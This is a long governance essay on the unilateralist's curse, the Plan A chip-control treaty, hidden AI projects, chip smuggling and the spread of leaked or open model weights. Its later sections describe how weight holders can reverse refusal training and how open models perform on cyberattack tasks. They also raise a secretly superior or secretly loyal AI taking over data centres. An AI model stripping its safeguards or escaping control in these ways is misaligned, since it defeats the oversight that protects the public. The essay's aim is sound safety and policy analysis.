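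The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when an arrangement needs everyone's agreement. If a treaty comes into force only once every signatory has ratified it, the most pessimistic government decides for all of them. Vetoes in the United Nations Security Council can have the same effect, although national interest explains some of them. One mistaken government can therefore block a settlement that requires unanimity, but a settlement that goes ahead without unanimity leaves the holdouts free to act alone.

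### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people in this position. Someone acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. The paper describes three ways to follow this principle.

The most obvious way to reduce the danger is for the people who can act to share their evidence and reasoning, which may lead them to agree. But they may not know who else can act, and the information they would need to share may itself be dangerous. People also go on disagreeing after hearing all the same facts.

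Each person can also correct privately for the curse. A careful person would reason that their decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and that in that case everyone else has probably judged the action to be bad. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each person should be in a model where the action is as likely to be good as bad. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do such calculations reliably, and the method requires at least a guess at how many others could act.

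An online essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, is more hopeful about this second way, though it points out that a fully rational group can't just decide to hold back. If everyone held back no matter what they thought, their inaction would carry no information, and each person would again have reason to trust their own judgement and act. The solution is for people who favour acting to do so only some of the time. In the essay's example, fifteen people could each publish a risky paper, and their impressions of whether it would do good are right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who favours publishing should do it with a probability of only about 15 per cent.

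With those numbers, the essay's formulas give a 43 per cent chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper and an 18 per cent chance that a good paper never appears. If everyone just followed their own impression, the chance of a harmful paper being published would be 99 per cent. A majority vote would get the answer wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so even perfect private reasoning works much less well than talking to one another. The essay cites research in which firms bidding in federal auctions corrected very well for the winner's curse. But those firms were competing in a familiar kind of market, whereas the founders of a secret laboratory would make their decision only once.

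Under the third way, people change how they act but can keep their own beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." In principle, almost any rule that picks a single decider would work, even letting the tallest person choose. More practical options are to obey existing laws and customs, to hold a vote among the people able to act, or, if they can't communicate, to imagine how the vote would go and follow that result. In the example of five people and a harmful action, a majority vote cuts the chance that the action is taken from 58 per cent to 3 per cent.

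Biologists managed something similar in 1974, when a large group of American researchers agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on safety guidelines. These researchers could find and talk to one another. The third way is harder across borders. If every researcher obeys national law and the laws differ, the country with the most optimistic government will allow the work, and the curse then applies to governments instead of individuals.

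A vote also requires deciding who can vote. Some people lack the means to act only because they decided long ago that the action was a bad idea, so excluding them tilts the result towards action. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether to count these people, and whether to count a nation that wants to vote but intends to act whatever the outcome. For a settlement, the defiant nation is the more pressing problem, because the principle works only on those who choose to follow it. It offers no protection against the apocalyptic residual, or against dissenters who think the settlement has no right to bind them.

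### When people share their mistakes

Both the at-least-one formula and the basic model of the curse assume that people act independently, but real people read the same papers and get excited about the same ideas, so their errors can be correlated. If all twenty actors in the example made exactly the same error, they would behave like one person, and the chance that anyone acts would be 16 per cent instead of 97. If the correlation between any two people's errors were 0.5, it would be about 65 per cent. Correlation makes the mistakes cluster, so there are more occasions when nobody acts and more when many people act at once, although on average three of the twenty judge wrongly in every version. A settlement that could handle one rogue laboratory at a time might not cope with ten in the same month.

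Malicious acts can cluster too. Bostrom expects that after one attack with a new weapon, people everywhere would have the idea in mind. A value of p estimated from quiet years would then be too low for the period after an attack.

Stickler et al. (2023) model groups whose members gather evidence until they are confident enough to decide. At each step, everyone sees the same observation with some fixed probability, and otherwise each person sees a separate one. In this model, people who decide early are less likely to be right than people who decide late. If that carries over to AI laboratories, the first one to conclude that a forbidden system is safe deserves less trust than those that take longer. But if it acts on that conclusion and the action can't be reversed, what the other laboratories conclude later can't change the outcome.

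The curse is milder for actions that can be reversed. If one state cooled the climate on its own, for example, other countries could try to counteract it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this could turn into an expensive tug-of-war, and that the damage may come before anyone notices the mistake. A settlement should mainly guard against acts that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a weapon recipe.

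### Do institutions already deal with it?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often manages the problem without anyone having to reason well. Many cities could afford to start cooling the planet with sulphate particles, but it seems very unlikely that one will do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries have long experience of negotiating such matters until the powerful ones accept a deal and overrule the few objectors. In other areas, institutions make use of bold mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. Most new businesses rest on ideas that the majority thinks worthless, yet the economy benefits when people try them.

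In each of these examples, somebody else can stop the optimist, or the optimist's failure hurts few other people, though Armstrong doesn't dwell on this. Where neither is true, the examples offer no reassurance. Armstrong's own exceptions fit this pattern well. He thinks the curse deserves special attention where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is new. He mentions experiments that alter flu viruses, which researchers defended with safety reviews designed for ordinary research. Rare disasters also leave little data, so people rely on their own models and reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse stronger. Writing in 2016, he said that future AI, though not the AI of the time, would fall under all of these exceptions.

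### Has acting alone mostly done good?

History provides the most awkward evidence against the principle of conformity. In the 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that their rule seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and dropped his work on the Earth's motion around the Sun, which they call "embarrassing". In the 2016 version they leave Galileo out, but still concede that people who defied their contemporaries often brought about what everyone now regards as progress.

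A blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this admission. It adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov to the list of people who did well to act alone. The post argues that plenty of forces already hold people back, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would hold them back further. It also argues that when an action really is dangerous, its opponents should describe the specific harm.

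Some of these examples don't fit the model very well. A commenter on the post observes that the curse assumes everyone involved is trying to serve the common good, and the officials Galileo defied did not share his values. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people remember successful rebels better than failed ones. Other commenters reply that technology has raised the stakes, because a modern invention can have irreversible worldwide effects. The post's defenders answer that every age has thought itself exceptional. The commenters who worry have the better case, at least for the narrow class of acts that could end a settlement. A long run of beneficial rebels is good evidence about ordinary risks but not about these acts, because nobody would be left to record one that ended everything.

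Bostrom and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their theory with a history in which defiance was beneficial. The first is that people may once have been much too obedient, and the curse happened to push them back towards a sensible level. Removing the curse would then help only if that obedience has gone. They suspect that it largely has in science, where careers now depend on originality. The second is that humanity may have been lucky. They argue in the 2013 version that centuries of luck may be less unlikely than they seem. The separate acts of defiance could amount to one big bet that science and innovation would turn out well, and a single bet can easily win even if it was unwise.

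The 2013 paper also raises the political objection that groups that are already powerful, some of them bad, would find it easier to act together if their members stopped breaking ranks. A cartel of mafia bosses, for example, is weaker if each boss is inclined to walk out. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most people with access to those documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an imaginary vote that also included the public might have supported it.

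An official who discovered that her own government was secretly breaking an AI treaty would be in much the same position as Ellsberg. If she deferred to an imagined vote among colleagues who knew the secret, she would probably keep quiet, and the other powers would lose their best chance of finding out. A settlement meant to discourage lone action therefore has to treat revealing a violation differently from revealing a weapon recipe, and give people like her a safe place to report what they know.

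## Could someone build frontier AI outside an international agreement?

Training a frontier system, one as capable as the best of its day, takes a vast number of specialised chips, and only a few factories make them. Most proposals for an AI treaty therefore start by counting chips, since insiders can't be relied on to report every violation. How well this works depends on how many chips go uncounted and how fast the number needed for a dangerous system falls.

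### Plan A

One of the most detailed proposals is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI forecasts, released in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but think they can delay it until the world is ready, and they propose delaying it until 2040. The plan is written as a story. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while other governments behave as they naturally would, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

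In the story, an American president proposes in the late 2020s that the United States and China regulate AI jointly. China accepts, partly because it shares the fear of losing control and partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Because neither side trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if each expects the other to cheat as hard as it can.

The two governments take control of new chips where they are made. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories in Taiwan, the United States and China can make them, so inspectors can check that every chip goes to a licensed customer. The governments also track down the chips already in use. They can find most of these because they sit in data centres that need a whole power plant's electricity, and they can trace many of the others through sales records.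 All the chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about the plan, put its initial cost at single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

AI development then speeds up again under a ceiling on capability. The existing companies still train the models, both countries raise the ceiling together and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the results. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant humans and spend the following years using huge numbers of these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

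AI at this level also makes economies grow extremely fast, which could upset the balance. If American output grew by 150 per cent a year and Chinese output by 100 per cent, and the two economies started equal, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years. Someone could also turn the technology that cures cancer into a biological weapon. The governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all parties monitor heavily. Any robot-built factory outside a zone, whatever it made, would then be evidence of cheating.

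In the story, once researchers are very certain that their AI systems are aligned, meaning that the systems reliably do what people intend, governments give those systems the final say over the most dangerous decisions. This happens around 2040. Presidents still run day-to-day policy, but if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. Superintelligence follows soon after, although Alexander says that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems need that long to confirm that it is safe. The chip controls therefore have to hold for only a decade or so.

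### How far could a hidden project get?

The AI Futures Project expects 98.5 per cent of existing chips to be found. As a worst case, it assumes that a government has hidden all the rest and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that this hidden project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors, and to gain a decisive advantage.

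A hidden share of 1.5 per cent is close to the team's worst case. The team's median estimate is that a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal would hide about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute, with an 80 per cent range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. These figures assume that American officials do their part competently.

In the story, the world has computing power equivalent to 200 million H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, by the start of 2029, so even half a per cent would be equivalent to a million. In the version with a hidden Chinese project, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 500,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in two months. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so the hidden project could match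 the frontier models of a few years earlier without much difficulty.

A hidden project would have much more trouble catching up with the current frontier. In the scenario, about half of the world's compute goes to AI research, so the legal projects have some 200 times as much for experiments as the hidden one. A reader of the plan asked why the hidden project would need ten years or more for work that an open race would have finished in about one. The team answered that compute drives most progress and the hidden project has very little. But this assumes that governments sign early. If they signed only after AI had begun to automate AI research, a hidden project would start with much better tools, and the team would worry about it much more.

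The team also expects cheating to become harder to hide, because by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring would expose a secret project. One team member puts the chance that lie detectors that good will exist by then at only about two in three.

These estimates come from a model whose builders had different intuitions and still call the subject very uncertain. One estimate is a chance of about 20 per cent that a hidden project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force its members to act. The team also estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal collapses or badly decays within ten years. If the two risks were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be about 40 per cent. Alexander cites two discouraging precedents: the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

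Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the agreement collapsed, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had ever signed, because legal data centres keep growing under Plan A. The plan would therefore put America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the neighbouring power could easily attack them and the owner would destroy them before leaving. This would protect the great powers from each other, but it would also make a hidden stock of chips far more valuable, since its owner would still have chips after both sides had destroyed most of theirs.

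### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China, but many have got through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

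Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reached this figure in two ways. First, it took indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Second, it estimated how many grey-market sellers operate in China and how much each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000. It is encouraging that the results are similar, but both depend on guesses. For example, Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

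Export controls are easier to evade than joint accounting should be, because the buyer's government has no reason to help enforce them. Selling the banned chips is legal in China, so dealers can look for customers fairly openly. Chinese companies can also generally rent chips in other countries without breaking American rules. Under Plan A, both governments would count every chip, regardless of where it was or how it got there. Even if a chip had been smuggled into an ordinary Chinese data centre, Chinese officials would have to declare it and American auditors could inspect it. Cheating would require keeping chips out of the count.

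One case from the smuggling record shows how such an audit might work. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Comparing deliveries with installed machines revealed the gap of about 50,000, but not where the missing processors had gone.

The smuggling record also makes 98.5 per cent look ambitious. Epoch AI's numbers imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5 per cent of that is 330,000. If an agreement had begun then, reaching 98.5 per cent would have required inspectors to find every legally sold chip and half of the smuggled ones, whose paper trails lead to front companies. By 2029 those old chips would make up only a third of one per cent of the stock in Plan A's story, so chips that a government hid shortly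 before signing would matter more.

A private group can buy on the same grey market. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If the forty-person laboratory bought 300 H100s and ran them for a year, it could do about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is less than half a per cent of a 10^27 run. Linking ordinary devices wouldn't help much either. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Alexander's blog, reports that the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, even though those machines had proper AI chips. It also gives the Plan A team's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret.

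### Better algorithms need fewer chips

These figures assume today's training methods, but researchers keep finding ways to produce an equally capable model with less computation. A common estimate is that the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three every year, and higher estimates put the factor at about six. The table shows what it would take to match a 10^27 run if either rate continues, again assuming H100s working at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

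| Time from now | Falling threefold a year | Falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^27 FLOP: about a million H100s for a month | 10^27 FLOP: about a million H100s for a month |
| 5 years | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP: about 4,000 H100s for a month | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP: about 120 H100s for a month |
| 10 years | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP: about 16 H100s for a month | 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP: one H100 for half a day |

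Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers, so even at the slower rate, a limit that now stops anyone with fewer than a million chips would not stop the forty-person laboratory in ten years. Chips will also improve, which the table leaves out. Alexander accepts that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, "trustless deals become impossible", because anyone could be hiding enough of that hardware.

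There are good reasons to doubt that either rate would continue for ten years under a settlement. Past gains came while the number of researchers and their supply of chips for experiments were growing quickly, and an agreement could restrict both. Many improvements also help only in very large training runs. A commenter on the plan estimates that around 90 per cent of progress depends on scale, and such progress would do little for someone with 16 chips. Other improvements consist of huge collections of training tasks, or software tailored to particular hardware, and these are difficult to copy from a published paper.

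Learning may also require some minimum amount of computation, which a sixfold annual fall in the computation needed for training would eventually reach. Judging by the human brain, this minimum could be low. On one rough estimate, the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, so a person does about 10^24 in thirty years of learning, a thousandth of a training run of 10^27 operations. But other estimates of the brain's computation differ by several powers of ten, and evolution gave people a head start, so the comparison can't establish what the minimum is.

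A sudden breakthrough would be more dangerous than steady progress, because inspectors would have no time to lower their thresholds. The Plan A team replies that breakthroughs that work with far less compute than frontier AI uses have been rare. But the history of modern AI is short, and a settlement that lasted for decades would give researchers much longer to find such a breakthrough.

The plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. Regulators in both countries steer companies to get most of their improvement from bigger training runs, since a hidden project can copy a method but not a million chips. They ban some efficient methods, such as ones that would stop people from reading an AI's reasoning, and companies make up for the loss with more compute. They also favour progress that is hard to copy.

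### Publish the research or lock it up?

Plan A would make almost all research on frontier AI public, including the code and training methods, but keep the weights secret. A hidden project could therefore read nearly everything that its legal rivals discovered. The team estimates that 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would reach hidden projects under this policy, compared with 47 per cent if auditors released only censored reports and 14 per cent if researchers lived and worked in sealed sites. Because compute provides about half of all progress in the plan, one of the authors estimates that a hidden project could use 38, 24 and 7 per cent of total progress under these three policies. The team calls its leak estimates very rough and says it has no expertise in security.

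The plan recommends openness anyway, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than hidden projects. If only officials and the companies can see the research, officials have to rely on companies with an interest in the outcome. Openness would let outside scientists find mistakes in a company's safety case, and would make it harder for a company or government to train an AI that is secretly loyal to it. It should also weaken the commercial motive for finding better algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once. This last effect may be small, because researchers like to publish and a company that let them do so might attract better ones. One of the plan's authors has since agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

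Some readers want the opposite policy. One would allow only vetted researchers to learn advanced AI methods and would make it a serious crime to pass them on, as governments do with nuclear weapons research. He argued that AI has advanced mainly because researchers shared their ideas, as Google did when it published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that this criticism overlooked the plan's limits on algorithms, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to a stricter version if governments had the will and could reduce that harm.

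Another participant pointed out that the governments most able to cheat would still know about the algorithms being kept secret. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and both are better than anyone else at running a secret project. The critic answered that publishing such an algorithm would be even worse, though he expected secrecy only to delay disaster.

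The critics have the better argument about small actors. Forty people with a few hundred chips have little chance of matching an entire industry's discoveries, but they can read its papers. Openness is safe against them only if regulators actually slow the discoveries down.

One reader thinks regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most. He imagines an Indian company publishing a dataset that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use but also makes it slightly smarter. A lenient national regulator approves it, other companies copy it, and by the time anyone shows that it was dangerous, banning it would take a confrontation between heads of government. Even halving the pace would help for a long time, though. At half the pace of the threefold trend, a 10^27 run would still need about 4,000 H100s for a month after ten years, rather than 16. A small laboratory would struggle to get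 that many, though a government could.

### A stricter treaty, and the states that refuse to sign

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, published a much stricter draft treaty in 2025. The treaty's aim is close to the international halt that Barnett and Scher favour. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

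These limits are low enough to outlaw the frontier systems of 2025, but better algorithms would make them less effective over time as well. If the trends continued, a 10^24 FLOP training run could match one of today's 10^27 FLOP runs after a little over six years at the threefold rate, or a little under four at the sixfold rate. After ten years at the threefold rate, someone could match it in a month using 16 H100s, without being inspected. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, while Plan A would publish much of that research.

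The two proposals also treat non-members differently. Under MIRI's draft, members refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to states that stay out. Given credible evidence that a state is building dangerous AI, members may respond with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, force. Plan A relies more on rewards. Countries that accept the rules get access to the AI systems, data centres on their own territory and a share of the new wealth. Alexander says that bringing them in isn't strictly necessary, because only the United States and China can do much with AI. Rodriguez and Cox describe an agreement that would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

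Alexander's view is reasonable as long as frontier training takes a million chips and the signatories control the factories. If the requirement fell to 4,000 chips, a medium-sized state could use chips it already owned or bought from smugglers. It could also host foreign laboratories that their own governments had shut down. The unilateralist's curse applies to governments too, so one willing host would be enough.

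Some states might stay out because they fear the order the agreement would create. One reader of Plan A imagines small countries that expect to lose all influence to an American and Chinese superintelligence. They secretly build weapons that could destroy the biosphere and threaten to use them unless they get a say. That may be far-fetched, but North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and treaty members would hesitate to bomb a data centre there. They could most easily use force against weak holdouts, but those states could probably have been bought off instead.

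### Can a lead make up for leaks?

Even if a rogue actor trained a 10^27 FLOP model on 16 chips ten years from now, the model would be ten years out of date. By then, the members of Plan A's agreement would have AI at the level of the most brilliant humans, running in millions or billions of copies.

The best reply to the worry about falling compute requirements is that a rogue's AI would still lag behind the best ones. This reply works well where the rogue has to defeat an opponent. An old AI would have trouble hacking software that a better one had already checked for flaws, or winning a war against a much larger robot army. Anyone who wanted to seize power would also need their own factories and robots, which are difficult to hide if inspectors watch for industry outside the growth zones.

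A lead helps much less against an attack that doesn't depend on relative strength. A model that can help someone design a germ that kills billions can still do so however far other models pull ahead. The settlement's superior AI would protect people only if its members had already used it to build defences, such as vaccines and air filters, or could use it to stop the attack before it began.

A lead also shrinks if the leader stops. Plan A holds its ceiling at the genius level for several years, during which published algorithms would keep improving, and a hidden project has no reason to stop at the same point. Suppose its only handicap were having one 200th of the compute. It would reach the ceiling in about five years if algorithms improved threefold a year, and in about three years if they improved sixfold. For the handicap to last ten years, annual improvement would have to stay below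 about 1.7-fold, which is roughly the rate if regulators halved the pace of the threefold trend, so that a threefold improvement took two years. This calculation is simpler than the team's own model and leaves out discoveries that don't leak and hidden chips that break down, but it shows how much the estimate of "more than a decade" depends on slowing the algorithms.

If the hidden project passed the ceiling, the legal projects would have to catch it, or raise their own ceiling before they knew how to do so safely. Whether all the chips and robots in Plan A would help at that point is disputed. The reader who doubted the regulators would rather dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them, which he thinks would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. He argues that a secretly superior AI could take over some of the world's many data centres and robots, but would have to build its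 own in plain sight if there were none. Kokotajlo replied that dismantling the factories might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter more if everyone else had stopped.

Plan A limits the danger by ending the standstill around 2040, when aligned AI takes charge of the most dangerous decisions and superintelligence follows. If the alignment work succeeded, a rogue actor would then face an opponent whose AI capabilities were no longer capped. Under a permanent halt, members would have to keep finding hidden projects indefinitely, even as those projects needed fewer and fewer chips.

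## What happens if the weights of a powerful model leak, are stolen or are published?

A hidden project needs many chips because it has to train its own model. Someone who obtains a finished model can skip the training, as the founders of the forty-person laboratory did when they obtained a copy of a permitted system. A settlement could therefore fail because one model's weights got out, even if every chip in the world was accounted for.

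Weights are much harder to contain than chips. The Chinese company Moonshot describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model of the three-trillion-parameter class, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Parameters are, roughly, the numbers a model learns. At one byte each, they take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and could be sent anywhere over a one-gigabit connection in under seven hours. An inspector can check whether chips are missing from their racks, but may find no sign that weights were stolen, because the owner still has the original.

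Nobody can undo a release. If 100,000 people had copies and governments erased 99.9 per cent of them, 100 would remain, and any one of them could be copied again. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor use of the model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it.

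The holder can also run the model unmonitored and alter it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic has banned accounts that used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that it could detect this use partly because Claude runs on systems it oversees. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that further training or compression can weaken a model's protections without reducing its performance. People do both for ordinary reasons, so they can remove safeguards without meaning to.

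### Theft, leaks and publication

A foreign intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, because the model is most valuable while few others have it and publishing it would alert the victim. Such a theft could immediately upset the balance between great powers, but small actors gain nothing until the thief also loses control of the model.

Criminals would rather sell stolen weights. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, describes underground markets that offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 per cent off. Some sellers promise a new account if the company blocks the first. A company couldn't cut off access to stolen weights as it can with a stolen account. Every buyer could also resell the weights, so the price would probably collapse and the model would reach people with little money.

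An insider with access to the weights can leak them without breaking in. One who took a bribe might deliver them to a single buyer, while one who thinks everybody deserves them would post them online. Hendrycks and colleagues count insider threats and "ideological leaks" among the security problems that have no purely technical fix. The at-least-one formula applies here too. If 500 employees can copy the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent. It falls to 2 per cent if only 20 employees have access.

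A laboratory can also slow the theft of weights by limiting its outgoing bandwidth. If its lines carried only 10 megabits a second, 3 terabytes would take four weeks to leave, which gives the staff time to notice. Such a limit is more practical for a model kept for internal research than for one that answers millions of customers, and it won't stop an employee who walks out with a hard drive.

Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone on the same day, usually legally, and it is routine. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese developers have kept publishing strong models since DeepSeek's surprised the world in January 2025. President Xi Jinping called for openness in a speech in July 2026, although he also called for security and control. Most small actors therefore don't need stolen or leaked weights, as long as the published models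 are good enough.

### How far do open models trail?

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so a four-month lag can still mean a considerable difference in ability.

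AISI's July 2026 report on two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, covered only cyberattacks. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, some suited to a technically minded novice and others to an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would be harder to attack.

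The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. The newest figure is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and comes from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running collection of its findings.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
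| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so the differences between rows don't establish a trend. The true gap may also be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, compares public benchmarks with private ones and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would increase Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight.

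Open models may also have more trouble with the hardest tasks. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 beat the other open models but scored far below the American ones and failed at the most difficult levels. The Decoder suggests that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) may explain the gap. If open developers rely on distillation, a settlement could lengthen the lag by restricting their access to the strongest closed models.

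Even if open models stay a constant time behind closed ones, everyone still gets each dangerous ability soon after it first appears. Suppose the lag is six months, and in January a closed model becomes able to guide a beginner through making a pandemic pathogen. By July, anyone can download a model that does the same, however much closed models have improved since. Six months to prepare may be enough to fix software, but it is very little time to protect a population from a new disease.

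The lag between closed and open models could change. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has observed came in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat them. If its lag of four to seven months held, open models would match those two between August and November 2026.

### What still limits a small holder?

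Someone who has the weights still needs chips to run them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3 terabytes of weights would fill 38 H100s, or 19 if the holder compressed each weight to half a byte. Even 19 is more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep without monitoring. Limits on chips can therefore restrict the use of a stolen model as well as the training of a new one.

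This limit weakens as developers fit the same ability into smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Kembery (2024) warns in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that AI governance relies on the "Big Compute" assumption that dangerous models need huge data centres, which governments can find. He expects small models, computing spread across many sites and published weights to undermine this assumption.

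Holders of the weights can also rent chips. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. LB.ua reports that criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models at the victims' expense. Control of chips would still limit how many copies a small actor could run, since a few chips are enough for one expert adviser but not for thousands of automated hackers.

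Of the things that limit attackers, better models most directly make up for a lack of skill. Hackers have used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike cited by Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. But Epoch AI's staff are experienced researchers, and a beginner with the same model might have got stuck.

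A cyberattack needs no special materials, but a biological attack needs ingredients, equipment and practice in a laboratory, which a model's weights don't provide. This limit will probably outlast the other two as AI gets cheaper. Automated laboratories or cheaper laboratory equipment would weaken it.

### Can developers make a released model safer?

The usual safeguard, training a model to refuse harmful requests, works poorly once people have the weights, because they can often reverse the training easily. AISI's testers found that safeguards hardly hindered them.

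Developers can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. Someone would then have to teach the model the dangerous ability, which a model trained to refuse already has. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the tasks it practised on, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent.

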